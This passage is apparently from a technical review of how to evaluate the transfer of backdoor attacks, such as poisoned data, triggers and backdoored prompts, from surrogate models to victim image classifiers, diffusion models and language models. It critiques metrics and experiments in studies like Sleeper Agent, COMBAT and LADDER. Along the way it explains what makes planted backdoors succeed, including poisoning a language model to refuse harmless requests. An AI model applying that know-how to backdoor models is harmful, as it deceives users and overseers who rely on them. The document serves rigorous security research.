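In a transfer test, the evaluator prepares an attack on a surrogate model and measures its success on a different victim model. The result depends on the choice of victims, the reference used for comparison, and the model pairs included in the average. Much of the research on these choices concerns adversarial perturbations. Most of its lessons about test design also apply to backdoors, but its success rates don't.

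### Before testing the victim

The evaluator first records what transfers from the surrogate to the victim and how the victim's owner uses it. For poisoned data, this record includes the owner's training settings.

The next step is to fix the trigger, the target class and the scoring rule before running anything on the victim. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *Pick Your Poison*, a study of which training examples an attacker should poison. They froze ten selected sets of poisoned examples and ten random ones, then fine-tuned nine other language models on them. But their results for each model use the selected set and the random set that worked best on that model. The comparison is still fair because both kinds of set get the same advantage, but the results describe an attacker who can try ten sets on the victim and keep the best. An attacker without that access would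 have to commit to one.

Keeping an image trigger fixed also means saving the triggered pictures as ordinary image files. These files store brightness in whole steps, so saving can erase very faint noise. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) recommends this step because several studies tested perturbations stored as unrounded numbers.

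The victim model should process the pictures as it would in normal use, including any resizing and cropping. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested perturbations made on a ResNet-50. The victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without the usual resizing and cropping and 87.79% with them, so skipping these steps slightly overstated the attack's success. The effect on a corner patch could be much larger, because the usual procedure for ResNet-50 resizes a picture to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps only the middle 224 by 224. This cuts 16 pixels from every edge, which completely removes any corner patch up to 16 pixels wide.

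### Choosing the victims

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* sorts transfer tests by whether the attacker and the victim match in dataset source, model architecture and class balance, which gives eight cases. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) includes class balance because a victim may change it to improve performance. This could matter for a backdoor, since an owner who evens out the classes by discarding pictures may discard some of the poisoned ones. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) keeps the balance matched and uses the remaining four cases:

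| | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Same dataset** | Matched case | Cross-model |
| **Different dataset** | Cross-dataset | Cross-model and cross-dataset |

If an evaluator tests a trigger only on the original model and dataset, and then on a new model with a new dataset, a drop in attack success rate (ASR) could come from the model, the data or both. Also testing each change alone separates the two effects. Pre-training data needs a separate check, because models with different architectures may have learned from the same images.

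The range of architectures tested can determine the conclusion. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) made perturbations on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a basic method, the perturbations fooled three other convolutional networks 34% of the time on average, but seven transformers only 3.4% of the time. The ranking of methods also depended on the model tested. One method fooled a convolutional network more often than another (91.5% against 85.4%), but fooled a small vision transformer less often (15.2% against 21.6%).

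A model's family is only a rough guide to how it will respond to poisoning. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on the same ten random poison sets and compared which sets worked best on each. They found that the results were more similar for some pairs from different families, such as Mistral and Qwen3, than for some pairs within the LLaMA family.

Transfer rates also vary between models of the same architecture. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested perturbations from two surrogates on 100 victim models. The surrogates had similar training but different random initial weights, and their transfer rates differed noticeably. The evaluator should therefore train several surrogates of each architecture with different seeds.

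### Two measurements on every victim

To judge a transferred attack, the evaluator needs to know how well an attack made for that victim would do. The transfer loss is the difference between the two success rates. Khan and colleagues, who moved backdoored prompts between medical models, call it the Backdoor Accuracy Difference (BAD) and pair it with a Clean Accuracy Difference (CAD). In simplified notation, the formulas of Khan and colleagues are

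$$\text{BAD} = \text{ASR}(f_t;\, p_t, \delta_t) - \text{ASR}(f_t;\, p_s, \delta_s)$$

$$\text{CAD} = \text{Acc}(f_t;\, p_t) - \text{Acc}(f_t;\, p_s)$$

Here *f*ₜ is the victim, *p*ₜ and *δ*ₜ are the prompt and trigger optimised on it, and *p*ₛ and *δ*ₛ are those optimised on the surrogate. The two terms of each formula use the same victim and differ only in the origin of the attack. For poisoned data, the evaluator would train the victim twice, once on data prepared with the surrogate and once on data prepared with a model of the victim's own kind. A negative BAD means the transferred attack did better than the reference.

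Other papers, including Abad and colleagues' 2023 survey and *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025), use "CAD" for clean accuracy drop, the loss defined earlier. The two measures can differ greatly. MedCLIP's own backdoored prompt lost 11.3 points of clean accuracy on MIMIC. If a prompt transferred from another model matched that prompt's clean accuracy, its Clean Accuracy Difference would be zero, but its clean accuracy drop would be 11.3 points.

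The second measurement is the clean-model baseline on each victim. Khan and colleagues treat the ASR of a clean prompt as undefined, but an evaluator could measure it by running the transferred trigger on the victim with the victim's own clean prompt. Transferring a clean prompt from the surrogate would be another useful control. If it lowers the victim's clean accuracy as much as the backdoored prompt does, the loss probably comes from the transfer rather than the backdoor.

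Some victim models make many errors even without an attack. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing a weak perturbation method with a stronger one raised the error rate of an ordinary convolutional network from 36.5% to 57.9%. For a model trained to resist perturbations, the rate rose only from 39.7% to 40.6%. Most of that 40% is probably ordinary error, which the published "attack success rate" includes.

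### When a small loss means a weak reference

A transfer loss near zero can mean that the transferred attack is strong or that the reference attack, the one made for the victim, is weak. The loss is one point if the reference attack succeeds 96% of the time and the transferred one 95%, but also if the rates are 30% and 29%. Khan and colleagues found a loss near zero on the DigestPath dataset, where the reference attack on QuiltNet had an ASR of only 82.0%, the lowest of their twelve.

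The reference attack in a transfer test can easily be weak. Muhamed and colleagues planted backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B and varied only which examples they poisoned, keeping the number fixed. Across three tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 3% to 80%. On a task where the trigger should make the model refuse a harmless request, random sets of poisoned examples averaged 4%, while a set found by a long search reached 72%. If the reference attack used a typical random set, almost any transferred attack would seem to lose none of its success rate.

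Optimising an attack on the victim doesn't guarantee a strong reference either. Muhamed and colleagues also chose poison sets with TRAK, which uses a model's gradients to estimate how much each example would help the attack. For each of three tasks, they chose a set on each of ten models and tested every set on every model. A model's own set was not the best one for attacking it in any of the 30 cases. If the source model made no difference, we would expect a model's own set to be the best in about three cases.

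The evaluator should put at least as much effort into the reference attack as into the transferred one, including the same number of attempts and the same freedom to choose settings. They should also publish both success rates alongside the loss.

### Reading a full matrix

The values in the matrix below are invented. Each row is the model the attacker optimised the attack on, and each column is the victim model. Models A and B belong to one family and C to another.

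| Source | Victim A | Victim B | Victim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 95% | 40% |
| B | 91% | 96% | 35% |
| C | 62% | 58% | 97% |

The reference attacks are on the diagonal. The transfer loss from A to B is 96 − 95 = 1 point, and from A to C it is 97 − 40 = 57 points. With 900 triggered inputs for each rate, the margin of error for the first difference is about 1.9 points, so the loss from A to B could be zero. The loss from A to C is far too large to be due to the choice of inputs.

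The same nine cells support very different headlines:

| Cells in the average | Mean ASR | Headline it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A to B and B to A | 93.0% | The attack transfers almost perfectly |
| All nine | 74.7% | The attack works three-quarters of the time across three models |
| The six off the diagonal | 63.5% | The attack works nearly two-thirds of the time on models it wasn't made for |
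| The four between families | 48.8% | The attack fails about half the time on a new family |

The overall mean of 74.7% is the least useful figure because a third of its cells involve no transfer. The off-diagonal mean of 63.5% excludes those cells, but it depends on how many related models the evaluator included. If a third member of the first family behaved like A and B, this mean would rise to about 71% even though the attack had not improved. For an auditor whose model is unrelated to the surrogate, the cross-family mean of 48.8% is the most relevant of the three, and the individual cells behind it are more useful still.

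The success rates in those cells also depend on the direction of transfer, as they did in Khan and colleagues' results. The attack from C succeeds on A 62% of the time, compared with 40% for the attack from A on C.

The diagonal shows that an attack made for C succeeds 97% of the time, so C's column is low because the other two models are poor surrogates for it, not because C is hard to attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, instead compares the result on the new model with the result on the source. For A to C, that gives a loss of 98 − 40 = 58 points, close to the transfer loss of 57. But if an attack made for C succeeded only 45% of the time, the transfer loss would be 5 points, while the survey's measure would still be 58 because it would count C's resistance to every attack as a failure of transfer.

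The clean-model baseline can also change how we interpret a transfer result. Suppose a clean version of C gives the target output for 30% of inputs, whether they carry A's trigger or C's. The transfer loss is still 57 points, but the backdoor accounts for only 10 points of A's success on C, compared with 67 points for the attack made on C.

To support a claim that one trigger works on every model, the evaluator must also record whether it works on each model for each input. A's trigger works on 95% of inputs for B and 40% for C, so it could work for both on anywhere from 35% to 40% of inputs. Yu and colleagues propose a strict test of this kind, in which a perturbed image counts as a success only if it fools every victim model.

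Their usual measure, the fooling rate, gives higher figures than an ASR because it is calculated only on pictures that already fooled the surrogate. Suppose a trigger works on 500 of 1,000 inputs on the surrogate, and on the victim it works on 450 of those 500 and no others. The fooling rate is then 90%, while the victim's ASR is 45%.

### Errors that inflate the result

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
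| The surrogate ensemble includes the victim | The same model appears in both lists, often with an ASR near 100% |
| The models share pre-trained weights | Surrogate and victim start from the same published file |
| The attacker tuned settings on the victim | The paper chooses settings by the ASR it later reports, and success falls on victims added afterwards |
| The datasets overlap | Both contain the same examples, and the ASR falls when the evaluator removes them |
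| The paper reports only successful pairs | The matrix has empty cells, or the pairs change between experiments |
| The new label set lacks the target class | The paper doesn't state which new label counts as a hit |

An ensemble attack, such as one version of *Sleeper Agent*, uses several surrogates at once. Wang and colleagues optimised perturbations on four convolutional networks together and averaged the success rate over 13 models, including those four. A simple ensemble method averaged 66.8% over all 13 models, but only 52.2% over the nine that were not surrogates. Leaving out the surrogates can also change the ranking of methods. CWA had a slightly higher published average than LGV (59.7% against 58.8%), but a lower average over the nine other models (43.2% against 44.4%).

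These rates count any wrong answer as a success, whereas a backdoor usually has to produce a particular one. With a chosen target class, the simple ensemble method's success rate averaged 26.2% over the 13 models, but it never exceeded 0.9% on the nine models other than the four convolutional networks.

Model names don't reliably show whether models share weights. Two hospitals may give different names to models they fine-tuned from the same download, and an attack that transfers between them shows little about transfer to unrelated models. One name can also cover several sets of weights. Wang and colleagues note that a popular software library has released newer ResNet weights that are more robust than the old ones. Naming the exact weights file for every model avoids both problems.

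Even a careful benchmark can tune an attack on its victims. Li, Guo and colleagues tried many combinations of attack settings and kept the one that lowered the victims' average accuracy most, to 42.42%. This is a reasonable way to find a strong common starting point for comparing other methods, but the result probably overstates how well the attack would work on new victims, for the same reason that reporting the best of several triggers does. The evaluator should therefore report results on a separate group of victims that were not used for tuning.

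Overlapping data can make a transfer test look broader than it is. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* builds triggers meant to survive distillation by anticipating the text that the student's owner will use. In one setting, the paper designs the triggers for Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and also distils on Alpaca. That setting can test transfer between models but not between datasets. The paper also tests datasets that the triggers weren't designed for, and a claim about new data should rest on those results.

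Some tests fill only part of the matrix. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) varies the surrogate's architecture and training method but keeps the victim the same, which fills one column. This can show that the choice of surrogate matters little for that victim, but not that the attack works on other victims. In the invented matrix, column A alone would suggest that the attack's success rate never falls below 62%.

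*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* averages its nine pairings over the three surrogate datasets for each victim dataset, so each average of three results includes one matched pair. Averaging the whole column for victim C in the invented matrix gives 57.3%, although the two transferred attacks average only 37.5%.

A new dataset may have no class that corresponds to the old target, as with the Swedish traffic signs described earlier. The prompt module in *Exposing Functional Fusion* learned its trigger on ImageNet100 and scored 99.89% on Caltech101, which has a different list of classes. What that score means depends on how the evaluator defined the target in the new list. If the target is defined as the first class, and that class was "bird" in the old list but is "accordion" in the new one, an attack that always produces the first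 class would score 100% but fail an attacker who wanted pictures classified as birds.

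## Transfer to another model that trains on the poisoned data

An attacker who supplies training data usually can't see the victim model that will be trained on it, but can prepare the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the victim. Published success rates for this kind of transfer range from 23% to almost 100%. They depend largely on whether the poisoned examples show the trigger together with the target label. If they do, the victim can learn the association from the data. If the examples contain no trigger and only imitate its effect on the surrogate, success depends on how closely the victim resembles the surrogate.

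In the experiments below, the surrogate and victim models use the same dataset. The code-model study mentioned earlier also changes the dataset, so it is a different test.

### Relearning and imitation

Suppose an attacker uses one classifier, the surrogate, to choose a patch, then adds it to some images of trucks and relabels them "bird". When a victim model with a different architecture trains on these images, associating the patch with "bird" lowers its loss. The victim can therefore learn the backdoor even if its layers don't resemble the surrogate's. A bad choice of patch can still weaken the attack, for example if the patch is too faint to learn.

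An attacker may want to keep the patch out of the training data so that nobody finds it there. Instead, they add faint noise to pictures of real birds, leave the labels correct and use the patch only at test time. No training picture connects the patch with "bird", so the noise has to create that connection indirectly.

One approach relies on gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. The attacker chooses noise that makes the altered birds change the surrogate's weights in nearly the same direction as patched trucks labelled "bird" would. A model trained on the altered birds can then respond to the patch even though none of its training images contained it. But the attacker can calculate these gradients only for the surrogate. If the victim is a different model, the same noise may change its weights in another direction, and it then learns little about the patch.

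A clean-label attack can also add the trigger itself to images of real birds. The victim model can learn to classify these images without using the trigger, so the attack's success depends on how easy the trigger is to learn.

### A trigger taught with changed labels

*LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most complete test of relearning. Its attack finds a trigger by evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best ones. The search tries each candidate on a surrogate model and favours triggers that people would hardly notice. The resulting trigger slightly changes a picture's low-frequency components, which are its gradual variations in brightness and colour. The attacker adds the trigger to training pictures and changes their labels to the target class.

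On CIFAR-10, the team searched for a trigger with each of four architectures, a vision transformer (ViT) and three convolutional networks, and then planted each trigger in victim models of all four.

| Surrogate | VGG16 victim | ResNet18 victim | GoogLeNet victim | ViT victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.86% | 99.97% | 99.82% | 99.48% |
| ResNet18 | 99.07% | 99.42% | 99.62% | 99.93% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.51% | 99.58% | 99.17% | 99.61% |
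| ViT | 99.52% | 99.88% | 99.40% | 99.66% |

The transfer loss for the 12 mismatched pairs ranged from −0.65 to 0.79 points, with a mean of −0.09. In seven pairs, the transferred trigger did slightly better than the one found with the victim's own architecture. A matching surrogate therefore gave no measurable advantage.

Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that whether a model learns a backdoor depends on the features in the dataset, the share of poisoned data and how much the trigger changes the image. None of these depends on the surrogate once the attacker has fixed the trigger. The explanation fits the table, but it also implies that an ordinary trigger should transfer just as well.

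The test was also easy. The default poisoning rate was 5%, or 2,500 relabelled pictures, while Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 to plant a backdoor with a plain patch. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 by Liu and colleagues, all ten rival attacks scored at least 97%, including WaNet, the warping attack that reached at most 59% in the 2023 survey with 2% of the data poisoned. When nearly every attack approaches 100%, a grid of surrogates and victims can't show much about which trigger transfers best. Lowering the poisoning rate until the matched attacks reached about 80% would allow a difference to show.

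The same paper includes two controls with unoptimised triggers, the BadNets patch and random noise. The table gives the size of each change as its ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noise results are for a ResNet18, and the BadNets and LADDER results are for a close variant of it. LADDER's surrogate was a VGG11, so its result involves a change of architecture.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Size of change | ASR |
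|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 2.74 | 98.24% |
| Random noise, low frequencies | 0.25 | 86.12% |
| Random noise, low frequencies | 0.50 | 95.89% |
| Random noise, middle frequencies | 0.25 | 99.96% |
| LADDER, low frequencies | 0.32 | 99.99% |

The optimised trigger beats the plain patch by less than two points, although it changes the image far less. Across the paper's five datasets, its lead ranges from 0.55 to 3.26 points. Optimisation seems to help more at low frequencies, where random noise of a similar size scores 4 to 14 points lower. At middle frequencies, random noise does as well as the optimised trigger.

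Low-frequency triggers also withstand image processing better, because blurring and compression remove fine detail first. After several kinds of processing, the average ASR of the middle-frequency noise in the table fell to 30.65%. LADDER averaged 90.23% in one test and 82.52% in another. The low-frequency noise averaged 81.51% at the smaller size and 91.70% at the larger, so the choice of frequencies seems to account for most of the resistance to processing.

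The grid of surrogates and victims shows that the attack works on several architectures. It does not show that optimisation made the attack more transferable, because neither control covers the full grid. To test that, the evaluator would have to plant the same random noise in all four victims at the same size and poisoning rate.

### When the surrogate chooses something other than the trigger

A surrogate can also help an attacker choose which wrong answer each class should receive. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* uses one trigger with several target classes, and the model's answer depends on the picture's true class. For example, patched cats and dogs might be classified as trucks, and patched ships as birds. The study uses a plain white square as its default trigger and optimises only the mapping from classes to targets.

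The method uses the surrogate to measure how similar the classes are, then groups similar classes and assigns each group a very different target. A victim can learn this mapping more easily than one that assigns similar classes, such as cats and dogs, to different targets. The main transfer test, on CIFAR-10 with five targets, varied the surrogate's architecture and training algorithm but always used a ResNet18 as the victim.

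| Poisoning rate | Surrogate trained like the victim | Range for five other surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 73.0% | 69.7–74.5% |
| 0.4% | 83.1% | 82.2–83.3% |
| 0.6% | 85.3% | 84.1–85.4% |
| 0.8% | 86.4% | 85.4–86.7% |
| 1.0% | 87.7% | 86.2–87.2% |

The paper also has a suitable control, a random mapping to five targets, which had an ASR of 50.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. Even the least successful surrogate in the table improved on this by 19 percentage points, so the benefit of optimisation carried over from one architecture to another.

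The small differences between surrogates are unsurprising because different surrogates may have produced the same mapping. Cats resemble dogs more than trucks in almost any competent image classifier. If the mappings are the same, the experiments are repeated training runs of the same attack. Publishing the mapping from each surrogate would show whether they are.

The choice of examples to poison can matter even more than the mapping, as the wide range of success rates in the study by Muhamed and colleagues showed. Pairing the trigger with the target output in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor.

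Muhamed and colleagues transferred their fixed poison sets to nine unseen language models and measured triggered loss rather than ASR. Triggered loss is the model's loss on the target output when the trigger is present, and a lower value means the model assigns that output a higher probability. The results depended on the target behaviour, so an advantage for one behaviour may not hold for another.

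Lower triggered loss doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. For a single token, a fall in loss from 3 to 1.5 raises its probability from about 5% to 22%. If another token still has a probability of 60%, a model that always picks the most likely token will still pick that one, so the ASR for that input stays at zero. To know how often the attack works on the nine models, we would need their outputs.

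### One perturbation for several diffusion models

The surrogate and the victim can perform different tasks. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues optimised triggers on image classifiers and planted them in diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. Adding the trigger to the starting noise should make a backdoored model produce a fixed picture, such as a hat or a cat.

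The triggers come from a method for making universal adversarial perturbations, which fool a classifier on most inputs. Fooling a classifier has no direct connection with drawing the target picture, a hat. The diffusion model draws the hat because the attacker trains it to do so whenever the trigger is present. The attack takes only a faint pattern from the classifier, and that pattern happens to make a good trigger.

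Han and colleagues claim that a single trigger works on any image and in all diffusion models. They tested three types of diffusion model and eleven samplers, the procedures that turn noise into a picture. But they made two triggers for CIFAR-10, one with a VGG classifier and one with a ResNet, and a separate trigger for a dataset of celebrity faces. The results support the claim that one method works across several types of model more clearly than the claim that one fixed trigger works on every model.

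The attacker here also trains the diffusion model, checks that the backdoor works and then publishes the model, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of attacks that only supply data.

Earlier attacks on diffusion models used triggers such as a grey box or a pair of glasses, which needed no optimisation on a classifier. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks already worked very well. They report a higher ASR than one of the earlier attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%, but they mainly wanted a trigger that people and automatic defences would miss. As with the low-frequency trigger, the success of these unoptimised triggers suggests that relearning explains most of the transfer.

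### Keeping the labels correct

The choice of trigger matters much more when the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator that adds faint noise to pictures, and poisoned only pictures from the target class. They alternated between improving the generator and training the surrogate model on its poisoned pictures, so that the surrogate behaved more like a real victim. The generator adapts the noise to each picture, so the attack transfers a rule for making triggers rather than one fixed pattern.

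In the main tests, the noise changed each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. The attack poisoned 5% of the whole training set, which on CIFAR-10 was half of the target class. ImageNet-10 contains ten classes from ImageNet, and the CelebA task sorts faces into eight groups by whether they have makeup, a smile and an open mouth. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 or a close variant.

| Dataset | Same architecture | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | ViT-Small-8 |
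|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.73% | 98.70% | 97.10% | 87.10% |
| ImageNet-10 | 83.78% | 88.22% | 80.89% | 23.11% |
| CelebA | 99.84% | 99.48% | 97.57% | 99.77% |

The attack transferred well to the two other convolutional networks, but its success on the transformer ranged from almost complete to very low. Huynh and colleagues attribute the transformer's 23.11% attack success rate on ImageNet-10 to the size of the dataset, because 13,000 training pictures may be too few for a transformer. They point out that the same architecture reached 99.77% on CelebA, which has over 160,000 training pictures.

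Dataset size may partly explain why the transformer didn't learn the trigger on ImageNet-10, but its clean accuracy makes this explanation less convincing. It classified 81.20% of clean ImageNet-10 pictures correctly, compared with 76.92% on CIFAR-10, so it had clearly learned the ordinary task. The number of poisoned pictures also differed: at a 5% poisoning rate, ImageNet-10 had about 650, CIFAR-10 had 2,500 and CelebA had more than 8,000. An experiment that varied only this number could separate its effect from that of dataset size.

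There is also no attack optimised on a transformer for comparison, so the published rate isn't enough to tell whether the transformer is hard to attack in that setting or the ResNet surrogate is a poor substitute for it. If an attack optimised on a transformer scored 25% on ImageNet-10, the transfer loss would be only about two points, and the transformer would be hard to attack. A score of 85% would mean that most of the loss came from using the ResNet surrogate.

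#### Telling a planted trigger from an adversarial one

Huynh and colleagues measured the clean-model baseline for the convolutional victims on CIFAR-10. They found that the generator could produce noise that caused misclassification even in models that had not been poisoned. To prevent this, the full attack penalises noise that causes a separate clean classifier to give the wrong answer. The team tested the attack with and without this penalty on both poisoned and unpoisoned victims.

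| Victim | With penalty, unpoisoned | With penalty, poisoned | Without penalty, unpoisoned | Without penalty, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 6.60% | 97.73% | 91.29% | 94.72% |
| MobileNetV2 | 13.66% | 98.70% | 92.54% | 93.91% |
| VGG13 | 4.61% | 97.10% | 79.81% | 93.17% |

Without the penalty, the noise transfers mostly as an adversarial perturbation rather than as a backdoor. Its attack success rate is above 93% on all three poisoned victim models, but it is already 80% to 93% on the unpoisoned ones. Poisoning adds only 1.4 points for MobileNetV2 and at most 13.4 points for any of the three.

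With the penalty, the poisoned rates are slightly higher and the baselines are much lower, so poisoning now adds between 85 and 92 points. The surrogate and the separate clean classifier shared an architecture, so the low baselines on MobileNetV2 and VGG13 also show that the penalty worked on other architectures. The transformer results have no equivalent baseline. If the transformer's baseline on ImageNet-10 resembled MobileNetV2's 13.66% on CIFAR-10, poisoning would have added less than ten points.

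#### What an unoptimised trigger achieves

On CIFAR-10, Huynh and colleagues also compared several attacks that keep the correct labels. A plain BadNets patch had an attack success rate of only 5.49%, even though it was fully visible and appeared on half of the target class's images. When Liu and colleagues changed the labels, a plain patch reached 98.24%.

An unoptimised trigger can work with correct labels if it is strong enough. SIG, an attack that adds a fixed pattern of stripes, had an attack success rate of 69.35% with changes of up to 25 brightness levels. With a limit of four levels, its rate was 0.78%, while the optimised noise reached 83.20%. With only 25 poisoned pictures, SIG reached 0.27% with a limit of 25 levels, and the optimised noise reached 72.31% with a limit of 16.

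These controls show that optimisation greatly improves a faint clean-label attack when surrogate and victim match. Huynh and colleagues didn't run them on the other architectures in their transfer table, so we don't know how large the advantage is there. The stripes need no surrogate, so changing the victim's architecture creates no mismatch. Their ASR on a transformer would be useful to compare with the optimised noise's 23.11% on ImageNet-10.

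### Poisons that never show the trigger

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested the harder case, in which the victim trains from scratch and the patch never appears in the training data. The attack makes a model assign patched pictures of one source class to one target class. Its poisons are correctly labelled pictures with faint added noise. The gradient method described above generates this noise, which changes each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker altered 500 pictures of the target class, or 1% of the training set.

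The first experiments, on three convolutional networks, used the same architecture for surrogate and victim but different random initial weights. The ASR was 85.27% for ResNet-18, 72.92% for MobileNet-V2 and 75.15% for VGG11. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. These rates cover only patched images of the source class. The team chose the pairs of source and target classes at random.

The ASR was much lower when the surrogate and victim had different architectures. The table includes the matched results for comparison. "Retrained" means that the team periodically trained the surrogates on the poisons made so far, to imitate what happens to a victim.

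| Surrogates | Retrained | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model of the victim's architecture | Yes | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
| One ResNet-18 | Yes | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNet-V2 and two ResNet-34 | No | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four models of the other two architectures | No | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six models, including the victim's architecture | No | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

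Poisons made on one ResNet-18 had an ASR about 44 points lower on MobileNet-V2 and 43 points lower on VGG11 than the matched attacks. In the matched ResNet-18 attack, cutting the number of poisons from 500 to 100 lowered the ASR from 85.27% to 49.76%, and cutting it to 50 lowered the ASR to 24.71%. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the ASR by more than removing 80% of the poisons did, but by less than removing 90%.

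Transfer also worked better from a VGG11 surrogate to a ResNet-18 victim (57.47% ASR) than in the opposite direction (31.96%), partly because the matched attack was about ten points stronger on ResNet-18 than on VGG11. Relative to the matched attack on the same victim, ASR still fell by 28 points from VGG11 to ResNet-18 and by 43 points the other way.

The per-victim rates are safer to quote than the paper's averages, which don't quite match those rates and combine victims with very different results. The two rates for the single ResNet-18 average 30.53%, but the printed average is 29.86%. For the ensemble that includes the victim's architecture, the three rates average 73.70%, but the printed average is 73.30%.

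#### Why did the ensembles do better?

Using several surrogates should help in principle, because noise that has the right effect on four different models is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them. Ensembles without the victim's architecture reached success rates of 42% to 70%, compared with 29% to 32% for the single ResNet-18 surrogate. The highest rates were on ResNet-18, which was not a transfer victim for the single surrogate because the two shared an architecture.

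The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ensemble size, because the ensembles also used different architectures and no retraining. A separate test by Souri and colleagues, in which all the surrogates and the victim were ResNet-18s, shows how much retraining can matter.

| Number of surrogates | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63.49% | 85.27% |
| Two | 64.70% | 87.40% |
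| Four | 74.81% | 88.45% |

Retraining raised the ASR by 22 points with one surrogate and by 14 points with four. If retraining also improves transfer across architectures, the mixed ensembles could have done better with it, and mixing architectures helps more than the transfer results suggest. But retraining might fit the poisons more closely to one architecture, in which case a single ResNet-18 without retraining might have transferred better than 29% to 32%. The missing experiments would test a single unretrained surrogate and a retrained ensemble on the other architectures.

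The table also shows that the transfer loss depends on the reference attack. On ResNet-18, the ensemble of other architectures scored 63.11%, which is 22.2 points below the retrained matched attack but only 0.4 points below one unretrained ResNet-18 surrogate. The closest comparison is with four unretrained ResNet-18s, which keeps the ensemble size and training procedure fixed and gives a loss of 11.7 points.

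Transfer may also improve when the models belong to the same architecture family. The ensemble of MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18, scored 70.30% on ResNet-18. That is about seven points more than the ensemble of MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, and slightly more than the 68.46% from the ensemble that included ResNet-18. However, the margins reported for matched ResNet-18 attacks are about four to six points, so repeated runs are needed before drawing a general conclusion about families.

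In the last row of the transfer table, the surrogates include the victim's architecture, an error described earlier, so the row doesn't measure transfer to an unknown architecture. The attack success rate is about 25 points higher on MobileNet-V2 and 30 points higher on VGG11 than with the ensemble of other architectures. Some of that gain could also come from using six surrogates instead of four.

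#### Controls and the limits of a match

A plain-patch control works differently here because the training pictures don't contain the patch. Without the noise, the victim is a clean model, so the control is to test a clean model on patched source pictures. The main results include the clean model's accuracy on source pictures without the patch, but not on patched ones.

Souri and colleagues' comparison with two older clean-label attacks gives some idea of what the baseline might be. All three attacks used the same class pairs, number of poisons and limit on pixel changes. The team made the visible changes in one of the older attacks, by Turner and colleagues, fainter to meet the limit. Both older attacks scored between 2.78% and 5.02% on the three architectures, while the new one scored between 75.96% and 86.60%. If all three used the same patch, the patch alone probably had little effect.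 But the older attacks also optimise their poisons on a model, so they aren't unoptimised controls. The comparison also uses matched architectures.

The choice of classes affected attack success even when the architecture stayed the same. VGG11 was the easiest of the three models to attack in that comparison, with a success rate of 86.60%. In the earlier matched tests, its rate was 75.15%, about ten points below ResNet-18's. Souri and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the class pairs, since a large object can dominate a picture even with a patch on it. A transfer test should therefore use the same pairs for every surrogate and victim.

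Huynh and colleagues later reran the attack and measured its success on triggered images from the whole test set instead of one source class. With 5% of the data poisoned and pixel changes of up to 12 brightness levels, the success rate was 60.90%. Souri and colleagues had reported 63.31% at the same pixel limit with 1% poisoned, but only for the source class. The later test used five times as much poison, so the similar rates don't show that the attack works equally well on one class and on all of them.

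A victim with the same architecture as the surrogate may still respond differently. Training the victim with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, lowered the ASR on ResNet-18 from 85.27% to 69.75%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, with 0.05% of the pictures poisoned, attacks with matching architectures reached only 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNet-V2. Retraining the surrogate had raised the ResNet-18 result from 22% to 44%.

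## Transfer to another model without retraining

In the transfer experiments above, the victim learned to associate the trigger with the target by training on the attacker's data. An attacker may instead apply a finished trigger to a model without changing its weights. The victim then can't adapt to the trigger, so the attack works only if the victim already responds to it much as the surrogate does.

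A trigger can transfer to another model without retraining only if the two models share features. A classifier converts a picture into a list of numbers, its features, before it chooses a class. A trigger optimised on a surrogate model changes those features in a way that favours the target class, but the same pixels may affect another model differently. If the trigger activates a detector for striped textures, it will probably also affect a victim model that detects stripes, but not one that relies on outlines. Models trained on similar data often learn similar features, so this kind of transfer is possible, but a given pair of models may share too few for it to work.

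### Prompts moved between medical models

In the attack that Khan and colleagues studied, the attacker uses both a learned prompt and a trigger on the new model. The trigger is a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the bottom-left corner, plus noise that changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Each of the four medical models computes features for the picture and for each class name combined with the prompt, then picks the class whose text features are closest to the picture's. For the attack to transfer, the new model has to process the prompt's learned tokens in a similar way to the original model, and the trigger has to move the picture's features towards the target's text features.

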